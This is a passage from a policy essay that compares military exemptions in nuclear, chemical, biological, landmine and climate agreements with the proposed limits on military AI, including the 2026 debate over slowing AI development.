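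Researchers also dispute whether winning would make a country safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) challenges the assumption that racing ahead without safety measures improves national security. History gives the assumption some support, since strong states have often deterred attacks by weaker ones. But military strength has usually been less likely to harm the state that holds it than AI is in these models. In Armstrong's model, the winner gets nothing if its own system causes a disaster.

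In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state that seemed close to dominating the others through AI. These rivals might begin with cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence.

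On this view a legal exemption matters much less, because a rival can sabotage a military data centre as well as a civilian one. In the two-state game, an expected loss of 2 from sabotage would deter a state as well as a treaty penalty of 2. But the rival has to know which project is dangerous and where it is, and an exemption hides the sites where a government would be most likely to put such a project. A rival that guessed wrongly might miss the dangerous project, or attack a harmless data centre and start a war.

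Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. One of its proposals is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. The cartel would reduce the need for sabotage if it worked, but it relies on a distinction that is especially hard to make for frontier models.

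### The September 2026 argument over slowing AI

American officials and AI executives argued over many of these points in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slowdown. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

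The same day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. He accepted that the technology had risks but said the United States needed to keep its lead over China. President Trump has also rejected the concerns about AI, arguing that China would benefit from American restrictions.

In the two-state game, Stanley is right about one-sided restraint, because a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, the worst payoff in the table. His criticism doesn't apply to restraint on both sides, which gives each state 3. Sanders's bill alone would restrain only the United States, but he has also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause.

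Amodei's proposal was mostly not unilateral either. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* lists three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and a company can accept evaluators without slowing down. Stanley could still object that the United States cannot reliably confirm that China is holding back. This objection is serious, and a military exemption would strengthen it.

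Exempting the Pentagon would let American forces continue to develop AI while companies slowed down, but it would probably not satisfy Stanley. He told his audience that the Pentagon wanted to harness the companies' lead, and a slowdown would reduce the supply of new models on which that plan depends. The department would then have a reason to pay for its own training runs, which is the leakage that critics fear. China would see the American military carrying on while American companies slowed down, and would have little reason to slow its own AI development.

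A limit on training might conflict less with the Pentagon's present needs than the phrase "unilateral disarmament" implies. Stanley said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and he described projects in contracting, intelligence and logistics. Much of this work could continue with existing models under an agreement that limited only the training of more powerful ones, by companies and armies alike.

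Stanley could answer that today's models won't be enough if China trains better ones. How much that would matter depends on how decisive a small lead in AI is, which neither he nor his critics can measure well.

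## Nuclear agreements and the military material they leave out

Governments have exempted military activity from nuclear agreements for more than half a century, long enough to show how states use these exemptions. The largest exemption lets five nuclear powers keep inspectors out of their weapons programmes, and all five have used it fully. No state has yet used a narrower exemption for submarine fuel, but three countries now want to. The clearest abuse was of a non-military exemption, which allowed peaceful nuclear explosions.

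### Who has to accept inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons.

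The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the standard text for safeguards agreements. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities". A state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check those accounts with their own measurements. Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in time to respond, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets that quantity at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

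The five nuclear powers have no duty to accept safeguards. The preamble to the safeguards agreement that the UK government (2018) signed says that non-nuclear-weapon states have undertaken "to accept safeguards", while treaty members in general have undertaken only to help the IAEA apply them. All five have instead voluntarily offered some facilities for safeguards. Each decides which facilities to offer, and the IAEA chooses a few of those to inspect.

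The offers began because West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would burden their plants, and perhaps leak their secrets, while American competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American facilities to inspection too. The resulting agreement, in force since 1980, covers every nuclear facility in the United States except those that the American government decides have "direct national security significance".

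Inspecting an American power station can't show whether the United States is making bombs, which it openly did for decades. The offers mainly spread the burden of inspection and give inspectors experience with new types of plant. They also require Britain and the United States to report transfers of nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons (IAEA, 2023).

The arms race continued under the exemption. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT entered into force in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The treaty probably didn't cause the increase, since the race began long before it, but it only required the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith about disarmament regarding their own arsenals.

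The exemption made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) acceptable to the three nuclear powers that joined at the start, though France and China still stayed out until 1992. Almost every other country also joined and gave up the right to nuclear weapons, and only nine states have them today. Defenders of military exemptions can therefore cite the NPT as their best example of an unequal agreement that restrained most of the world. However, the treaty did not restrain the rivalry between the states with the most weapons.

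### Paragraph 14, step by step

The NPT prohibits nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so a country that has renounced nuclear weapons may still build a submarine reactor. Italy, the Netherlands and other countries considered nuclear-powered ships in the 1960s. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement sets out what a country must do before it removes naval reactor fuel from safeguards.

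The state first informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that it is not breaking an earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes, such as one made to the country that sold it the uranium. It must also make clear that the material will not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.

The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that must identify, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards stop only while the material is in the military activity and resume as soon as it returns to a peaceful one.

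While the material is outside safeguards, the state must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports. Inspectors can compare these figures with what they measured before the fuel left safeguards and with the spent fuel that returns, perhaps decades later. Paragraph 14 gives them no right to check the figures in between.

The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures, reporting and similar matters. Under the IAEA text, it "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The IAEA can therefore insist on better reporting, but it can't refuse an arrangement because it objects to the submarine.

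The same agreement also lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment. Paragraph 14 has no upper limit, although a fleet of submarines may need tonnes of fuel.

The text also doesn't define where the military activity begins. A reactor at sea clearly qualifies. A factory that makes only submarine fuel, or a store that holds it, might qualify too, and if so, the exemption hides a much larger part of a country's nuclear industry. It is also unclear whether "the Agency" that must agree is the IAEA's staff or its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states.

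Some lawyers deny that paragraph 14 is a gap in the treaty, because it regulates submarine fuel and lacks only a worked-out model. That is a fair reading of the text, but the model will determine how much inspectors see. The IAEA Board can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no material "required to be safeguarded". Paragraph 14 uses almost the same words for submarine fuel, so the Board could argue that this power extends to that fuel. The state would answer that safeguards on the fuel were legally suspended.

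### Three submarine programmes

No country has yet concluded an arrangement of this kind, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Canada announced a nuclear submarine fleet in 1987 but cancelled it two years later. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are now negotiating. Paragraph 14 is usually called Article 14 in national agreements based on the standard text.

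| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Article 14 | Article 13 of a four-party agreement | Article 14 |
| Fuel | Highly enriched | Low-enriched | Low-enriched, up to 20% |
| Source of the fuel | Sealed reactors from its partners | Brazil's own plants | Imported uranium, made into fuel in Korea |
| First submarine | Early 2030s | 2038 | Launch in the mid-2030s |

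Australia's programme began in September 2021 with AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States, and should eventually give it eight submarines. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) lists what negotiators are discussing: what Australia must report and let inspectors verify before fuel enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement lasts, and when normal safeguards resume. Inspectors have already visited a naval base and the planned shipyard, taken environmental samples and studied satellite images.

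The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna has explained that the partners' cooperation agreement, in force since January 2025, forbids them to deliver nuclear material or equipment until the arrangement exists. The Mission's *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement for all three partners, reports that the negotiations were still going on in June 2026.

In the same statement, the partners promise more than paragraph 14 requires. They claim that the IAEA will be able to confirm at every stage of a submarine's life that Australia has diverted no declared material. The IAEA can't do that if safeguards don't apply, so the promise depends on extra measures that Australia accepts voluntarily and on the design of the reactors. Australia will receive the reactors as complete, welded units. To divert the fuel, it would have to cut a unit open and process the contents chemically, and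 inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. But American and British submarine reactors use weapons-grade uranium, and one core holds many times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

Brazil has worked on its nuclear submarine since 1979. In March, the admiral in charge, Alexandre Rabello de Faria, gave 2037 as the completion date in an interview with Correio Braziliense (*Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear*, 2026). By September the date had slipped to 2038, and the navy said it needed another $194 million a year (Petrov, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, 2026). Engineers are still assembling a prototype of the reactor on land.

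Brazil's safeguards agreement also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency, and it mentions submarines by name (IAEA, 2024). Brazil opened talks on "special procedures" in December 2021. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wants strict inspections, but according to Correio Braziliense, the Brazilian side fears that they could reveal sensitive details. The standard agreement partly addresses this concern by letting inspectors examine sensitive design information on the state's premises without taking copies, though this protects documents better than it protects what inspectors can see inside a submarine.

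Brazil's low-enriched fuel can't be used in a bomb as it is. But Brazil has its own enrichment plants, and enriching uranium to just under 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A shipment missing from a fuel factory would therefore be more worrying in Brazil than in a country without such plants. However, IAEA teams already visit the submarine programme's sites, according to a working paper published by the United Nations, and Argentina, once Brazil's nuclear rival, takes part in the inspections.

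South Korea came last, giving formal notice in September and holding its first technical meeting with the IAEA on 8 October, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the arrangement is in effect a precondition for fuel, because Washington would not supply nuclear material if the talks went badly. This gives the IAEA more influence than paragraph 14 does. The details of the arrangement are important because of South Korea's history. Rauf (2026) recalls that the IAEA found the country had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in experiments it failed to report. Since 2007, however, the IAEA has concluded every year that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

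### The dispute over precedent

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argued in InDepthNews in November 2025 that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements would set precedents for every later applicant, possibly including South Korea and Japan. South Korea has since applied. Iran would be a more troubling applicant, and it told the IAEA in 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors in the future. If Iran asked for Australia's terms, other governments would have to explain why the same rule should work differently for a country they trust less.

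China wants the IAEA's Board and all its member states to decide how the agency monitors submarine fuel. China's ambassador, Li Song, repeated the demand at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. He described the South Korean plan as the second transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, after AUKUS. China has an interest of its own, because the Australian submarines would probably operate mostly against its navy.

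The AUKUS partners reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and set no limit on enrichment. In the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain called the suggestion that they would bypass the Board "categorically false". In *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, the partners also argue that submarine programmes differ too much for a single model, and that interference by other states would itself set a harmful precedent. The IAEA has always negotiated safeguards confidentially with individual states.

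The partners have the better legal argument about who negotiates, but they are less convincing about what happens afterwards. The director general will send Australia's arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", which could mean voting to approve it or only taking note of it. The IAEA could also set common minimum conditions even though programmes vary. For example, it could require every applicant to keep fuel factories under full safeguards, whatever the design of its submarines.

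No state has used paragraph 14 so far, so the lack of abuse is weak evidence that it is safe. States that secretly worked on nuclear weapons did so without the exemption. Iraq built undeclared facilities in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared ones, and inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. A government determined to cheat has a reason to avoid a formal exemption, because claiming one would alert inspectors to where they should look.

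### Guarding civilian material

Nuclear agreements also leave military material out of their rules on theft. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material at first covered mainly peaceful material in international transport. A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended it to peaceful material and facilities within each country. The amended text expressly excludes material that a state uses or retains for military purposes. In the preamble, the parties state their understanding that such material already receives "stringent physical protection".

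The four nuclear security summits held between 2010 and 2016 had similar limits. The first communiqué noted that each state is responsible for all its nuclear material, including what it uses in weapons, but almost all of the practical work concerned civilian sites, such as research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. Ukraine, for example, shipped out the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, estimated at the time that 83% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material was in military and other non-civilian programmes.

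Starting with the other 17% made sense because some of it was in lightly guarded universities, in countries willing to give it up. Governments also keep the location and defences of their warheads secret, and a published standard could help a thief.

Military nuclear material has not always been well guarded. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country without knowing it. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters reached the outer wall of a building in Tennessee that stored weapons-grade uranium. Despite the exemption, the United States helped Russia improve security at military sites after the Cold War through bilateral programmes. But because those sites were exempt, this cooperation depended on political relations, and Russia ended most of it in 2014.

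No state is known to have moved civilian material into its military stock to escape the convention. The guards and fences it requires cost too little to make that worthwhile. The exemption therefore doesn't seem to have encouraged such transfers, but it left most of the dangerous material without international rules.

### The exemption for peaceful explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The United States carried out 27 such explosions and the Soviet Union more than 100. A device that moves earth can also destroy a city, so the NPT banned non-nuclear-weapon states from making any "nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. The treaty instead offered these states the benefits of explosions carried out for them by the nuclear powers, but no state ever used this service.

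India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with American heavy water, on the understanding that India would use the reactor peacefully. India argued that a peaceful explosion was consistent with that promise. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation, and after the test it ended nuclear cooperation with India. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

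The American and Soviet governments faced the same problem in their own treaties. In July 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but left peaceful explosions for a separate agreement. Without that second agreement, either side could have tested a larger warhead and claimed the explosion was for excavation.

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could identify each one and confirm its size. For groups above 150 kilotons in total, the other side had the right to send observers. Neither treaty entered into force until 1990, though both governments said they would respect the limits in the meantime.

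The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and banned every nuclear explosion. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but settled for a clause that lets a future conference consider allowing them, by consensus and only if they bring no military benefit. The treaty still isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

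India could use the word "peaceful" in this way because its promise depended on an object's purpose, and the same object could serve peaceful or military uses. The American and Soviet negotiators avoided this problem by limiting the size of explosions, which they could measure, and applying the limit to every purpose.

### Treaties that limited the armed forces

The superpowers eventually reduced their own arsenals through treaties that dealt only with those arsenals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors had the same right at a plant in Utah.

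The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked like it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed, and the inspectors did not need to open either missile.

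The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, limited long-range forces. Under New START each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the owner could keep under covers. Both governments accepted foreign officers at some of their most secret bases, which weakens the argument that inspection and military secrecy are incompatible.

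The arms control treaties between the United States and Russia limited missiles, launchers and deployed warheads, but they did not limit stocks of plutonium, and inspectors did not track warheads through to dismantlement. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

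The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, roughly a sixth of the 1986 peak. The fall is due partly to the treaties and partly to the end of the Cold War and voluntary cuts. The NPT, which exempted these weapons, limited how many countries had them, but reducing the largest arsenals took separate agreements. Those agreements needed only two signatures, and CNAS lists having few necessary parties among the conditions that make arms control more feasible.

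### Where the comparison with AI fails

Fujimoto and Benz take three differences between nuclear weapons and AI from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons are physical and need a large industry, while AI is digital. AI may also change substantially during a single negotiation, whereas nuclear weapons evolved over decades.

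The second difference matters most for exemptions. Safeguards rely on uranium being in only one place at a time. If a state moves 100 kilograms into a submarine programme, its civilian stock falls by 100 kilograms, and inspectors can record the change. But a ministry can copy a model onto a military network without removing the civilian copy, so the inspectors' count stays the same.

Chips are like uranium in that inspectors can count them and notice when they move. The largest training runs also need data centres that satellites can see. But a chip that returns from a military site normally keeps no record of what it computed comparable to the physical evidence in spent submarine fuel, which shows how long and how hard the reactor ran.

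Fujimoto and Benz also point out that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Researchers have no equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Nuclear negotiators could set limits in kilotons and kilograms, which closely matched the danger. A limit on training compute is cruder, because developers can get more capability from the same compute as their methods improve.

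Even with good measurements, negotiators would struggle to keep up with changes in military AI. Australia and the IAEA have spent five years discussing one exemption, for a reactor technology that navies have used since the 1950s, and have not finished. In roughly the same period, language models have gone from writing short passages of code to breaking into companies' networks. If an arrangement for military AI took as long to negotiate, armies would probably have already replaced the systems it described.

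## Exemptions in chemical, biological, landmine and climate agreements

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left out the weapons programmes of five states. Chemical, biological, landmine and climate agreements conceded much less to armed forces, with mixed results. Inspectors watched armies destroy the world's declared chemical weapons. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. The United States did not join the landmine treaty, whose negotiators refused it an exception, or the Kyoto climate agreement, whose negotiators granted part of what it requested.

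### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, has no military exemption. Article I, in the text that NTI publishes, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty supplemented the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had banned only the use of biological weapons.

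The Biological Weapons Convention lets armies keep some dangerous germs for "protective" purposes, because a laboratory can't test an anthrax vaccine or detector without anthrax. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban is therefore not absolute and depends on types, quantities and purposes. The convention doesn't specify what quantity is too large.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention also bans weapons and equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment this covered. The United States objected that a state should not decide this alone, and argued that the ban covers items whose design shows that they are for hostile use. The ICRC comments that few weapons or delivery devices would meet that test. A crop sprayer, for example, can spread either pesticide or anthrax.

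The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. Its institutes developed anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons for the armed forces. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

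In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to send inspectors. The United States could only consult the Soviet government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989.

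In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites. They never settled the rules for visiting military sites, and the visits stopped within a few years.

The permission for protective work gave Biopreparat a cover story, since a vaccine institute has a legitimate reason to grow anthrax. But the lack of inspection probably mattered more. No vaccine programme needs a factory that can make anthrax by the tonne, and inspectors could have recognised such a factory without knowing anyone's intentions. The Soviet military programme hid in civilian institutes, the reverse of the leakage that critics of AI exemptions fear, so a treaty that inspected only military sites would have missed it.

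American biodefence work later raised doubts too. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, and used it to grow harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine, because Russian scientists had reported making one.

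The American government called all three projects defensive, and there is no good evidence that it wanted a weapon. A defender needs to know what an attack might look like. But government lawyers had disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal, because Article I allows germs and toxins for protective purposes, while its ban on weapons has no such exception. The United States had also left the projects out of the declarations that parties exchange each year. Weeks earlier it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to protect biodefence secrets. A foreign government that discovered the three projects would have had trouble telling them from the start of an offensive programme.

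### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans chemicals according to their purpose, but it adds numerical limits and inspectors. Its 193 parties may use toxic chemicals for industry, research, medicine and law enforcement, and to develop protection against chemical weapons. They may also use them for military purposes that don't depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

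The Chemical Weapons Convention limits its exemption for protective work much more tightly than the Biological Weapons Convention does. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, in total for all permitted purposes. It must make most of this in one small plant, which inspectors visit. A tonne could kill many people but is far too little to supply an army in a war.

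Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked stockpiles at military depots and monitored the plants that destroyed them. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that governments had declared. These weapons had some military use. CNAS points out that even the threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim. It thinks most states gave up chemical weapons because of the suffering they cause and the fear that an enemy would respond in kind.

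Some governments have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention without relying on an exemption. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but went on to use chemical weapons. Britain holds Russia responsible for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, though Russia denies it.

The law-enforcement exception has caused more trouble. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a weapon against enemy soldiers, which CNAS calls perverse. A practical reason for the battlefield ban is that troops under a gas attack can't easily tell tear gas from a deadlier chemical and may retaliate with one.

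In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a sedating gas, stormed the building and killed the militants. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. British scientists later found traces of two drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, on survivors' clothing and in a urine sample.

Russia treated the operation as counter-terrorism, so it could claim the law-enforcement exception. The convention requires parties to declare the chemicals they hold for riot control, but its definition of a riot control agent excludes drugs that knock people out for hours. The convention also doesn't list which other chemicals police may use. A government could therefore develop sedating weapons for its police and later give them to its army.

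The parties narrowed this exception in December 2021, 19 years after the siege. They decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against. The decision interprets the convention without amending it, so a government that rejects the interpretation may ignore it. Even so, the decision removed much of the legal justification for developing these weapons.

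### Managed access

The chemical convention allows a challenge inspection when one party suspects another of cheating. The accuser may name any site in the other country, including a military base. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. Otherwise inspectors travel to the country and secure the site's perimeter while they negotiate over what they may see inside. The host must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival.

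Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to test samples only for banned chemicals, so that the analysis doesn't reveal the recipe for a fuel or a coating. If a base has many similar buildings, the inspectors can choose some at random. The host may refuse full access to a room, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room contains nothing prohibited.

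No state has requested a challenge inspection in the nearly 30 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, including Britain after the Salisbury attack. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. The four or five days before inspectors gain access may be long enough to move a small laboratory, though chemical traces are hard to remove.

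The lack of requests makes it hard to judge how well the procedure works. It may have deterred some cheating, since governments can't rule out a request. Countries have also tested it on themselves. Britain, for example, held practice inspections at its own military sites while diplomats were still negotiating the convention. These exercises suggest that managed access can protect secrets when the host cooperates, but they can't show what happens when the host is hiding a violation.

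### Landmines: an exemption refused

In September 1997, governments met in Oslo to complete a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, where mines help defend Seoul, about 50 kilometres from the border, against a North Korean invasion. It also wanted to keep the anti-personnel mines that protect some of its anti-tank mines. By the end of the meeting, it was asking for time to phase out the mines in Korea rather than for a permanent exception.

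The other governments refused to give the United States an exception, partly because it would have encouraged other countries to ask for their own. The Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations. In December, 122 countries signed it, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), but the United States did not.

The treaty still allows for some military needs. It bans only mines that a person sets off, so armies may keep anti-vehicle mines, including those that explode if someone tampers with them. They may also keep a small number of anti-personnel mines for training in detection and clearance. However, the negotiators refused to make an exception for one country.

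Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that 166 countries belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty before the recent withdrawals. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013. More than half of the mine-affected members reduced their known contamination in 2024, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*.

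Casualties have since risen to at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020, which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, where many civilians have returned home since the Assad government fell. The increase therefore reflects wars in countries outside the treaty more than violations by its members.

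For a long time, the American refusal to join the Mine Ban Treaty did less harm than might be expected. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and scarcely used them after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had no legal duty to abstain. The treaty may have influenced this, since many American allies had joined and would not help the United States lay mines. But the restraint depended on policy, which changed when President Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 and the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on their use in 2025.

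Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes evidence from the campaigners' latest annual report that American forces may have dropped Gator mines in Iran in March 2026. The evidence concerns anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, but the Gator system normally scatters anti-personnel mines with them. It is one of the mixed systems that the United States tried to protect in 1997.

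Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, the first members ever to do so. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Poland's withdrawal, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Now that Lebanon has joined, the treaty still has 162 members, while 35 states remain outside, including China, India, Russia and the United States (Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*).

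Ukraine could not leave the treaty in the same way, because a member that gives notice during an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine instead says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, and it makes and uses anti-personnel mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow such a suspension.

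Defenders of exemptions can argue that a more flexible treaty would have kept all six countries inside. An escape clause like those in trade agreements might have let them lay mines on a threatened border, report where they were and remove them later. But the emergencies that would trigger the clause are when mines are most useful to an army and when they do most of their harm. A Korean exception would not have helped the five European countries, though it might have encouraged Finland, which joined only in 2012, to demand its own.

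Refusing the exemption gave the treaty a simple rule that most of the world obeyed for more than 25 years. But the largest military powers did not join, and some members bordering Russia left once they feared an invasion. A ban on mines can do good without the largest powers, because a field that one army leaves unmined is safer whatever other armies do. The treaty's record is therefore encouraging for an AI rule that could also do good without them, but less encouraging for a cap on frontier models, which would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out.

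### Kyoto: an exemption granted

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. The American limit was 93% of the 1990 level. Governments adopted a separate decision the same day that settled which emissions count towards a country's total. The UNFCCC publishes this decision with the protocol.

The decision required countries to report two kinds of emissions that matter to armed forces separately from their national totals. One came from bunker fuel, which is sold to ships and aircraft for international transport and mostly supplies civilian shipping and airlines. The other came from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations". The word "military" does not appear in either of the paragraphs that set out these exclusions. Emissions from other operations had to be counted in the total of at least one of the countries involved.

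The Pentagon had asked for a much broader exemption covering all military operations and training, but no other agency or White House office supported it, according to an internal American memo from November 1997 (National Security Archive, *Climate Treaty*, 1997). The State Department opposed raising any exemption at Kyoto because it thought the attempt might fail. But American diplomats had already given the Russian delegation a paper on 31 October asking for support for "some kind of national security or national emergency provision" (National Security Archive, 1997).

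The Pentagon then offered to accept a package of narrower measures. It wanted an exemption for military bunker fuel and for emissions from American bases abroad to count as American. The United States was closing bases and bringing troops home, so counting those emissions would have made its target easier to meet. The Pentagon also asked for an exemption for multilateral operations, which it interpreted to include all overseas training, and for a promise to exempt operations and training from any domestic climate rules.

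An internal fact sheet, the National Security Archive's *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), gives the official reasons for the exemptions. The administration did not want a country to avoid a peacekeeping mission for fear of exceeding its emissions limit, or an ally to refuse to sell fuel to American forces. It also wanted to keep its forces ready to fight. Operations and training produced 58% of the Defense Department's emissions. Emissions from operations and training inside the United States still counted towards the American total, as did those from domestic bases.

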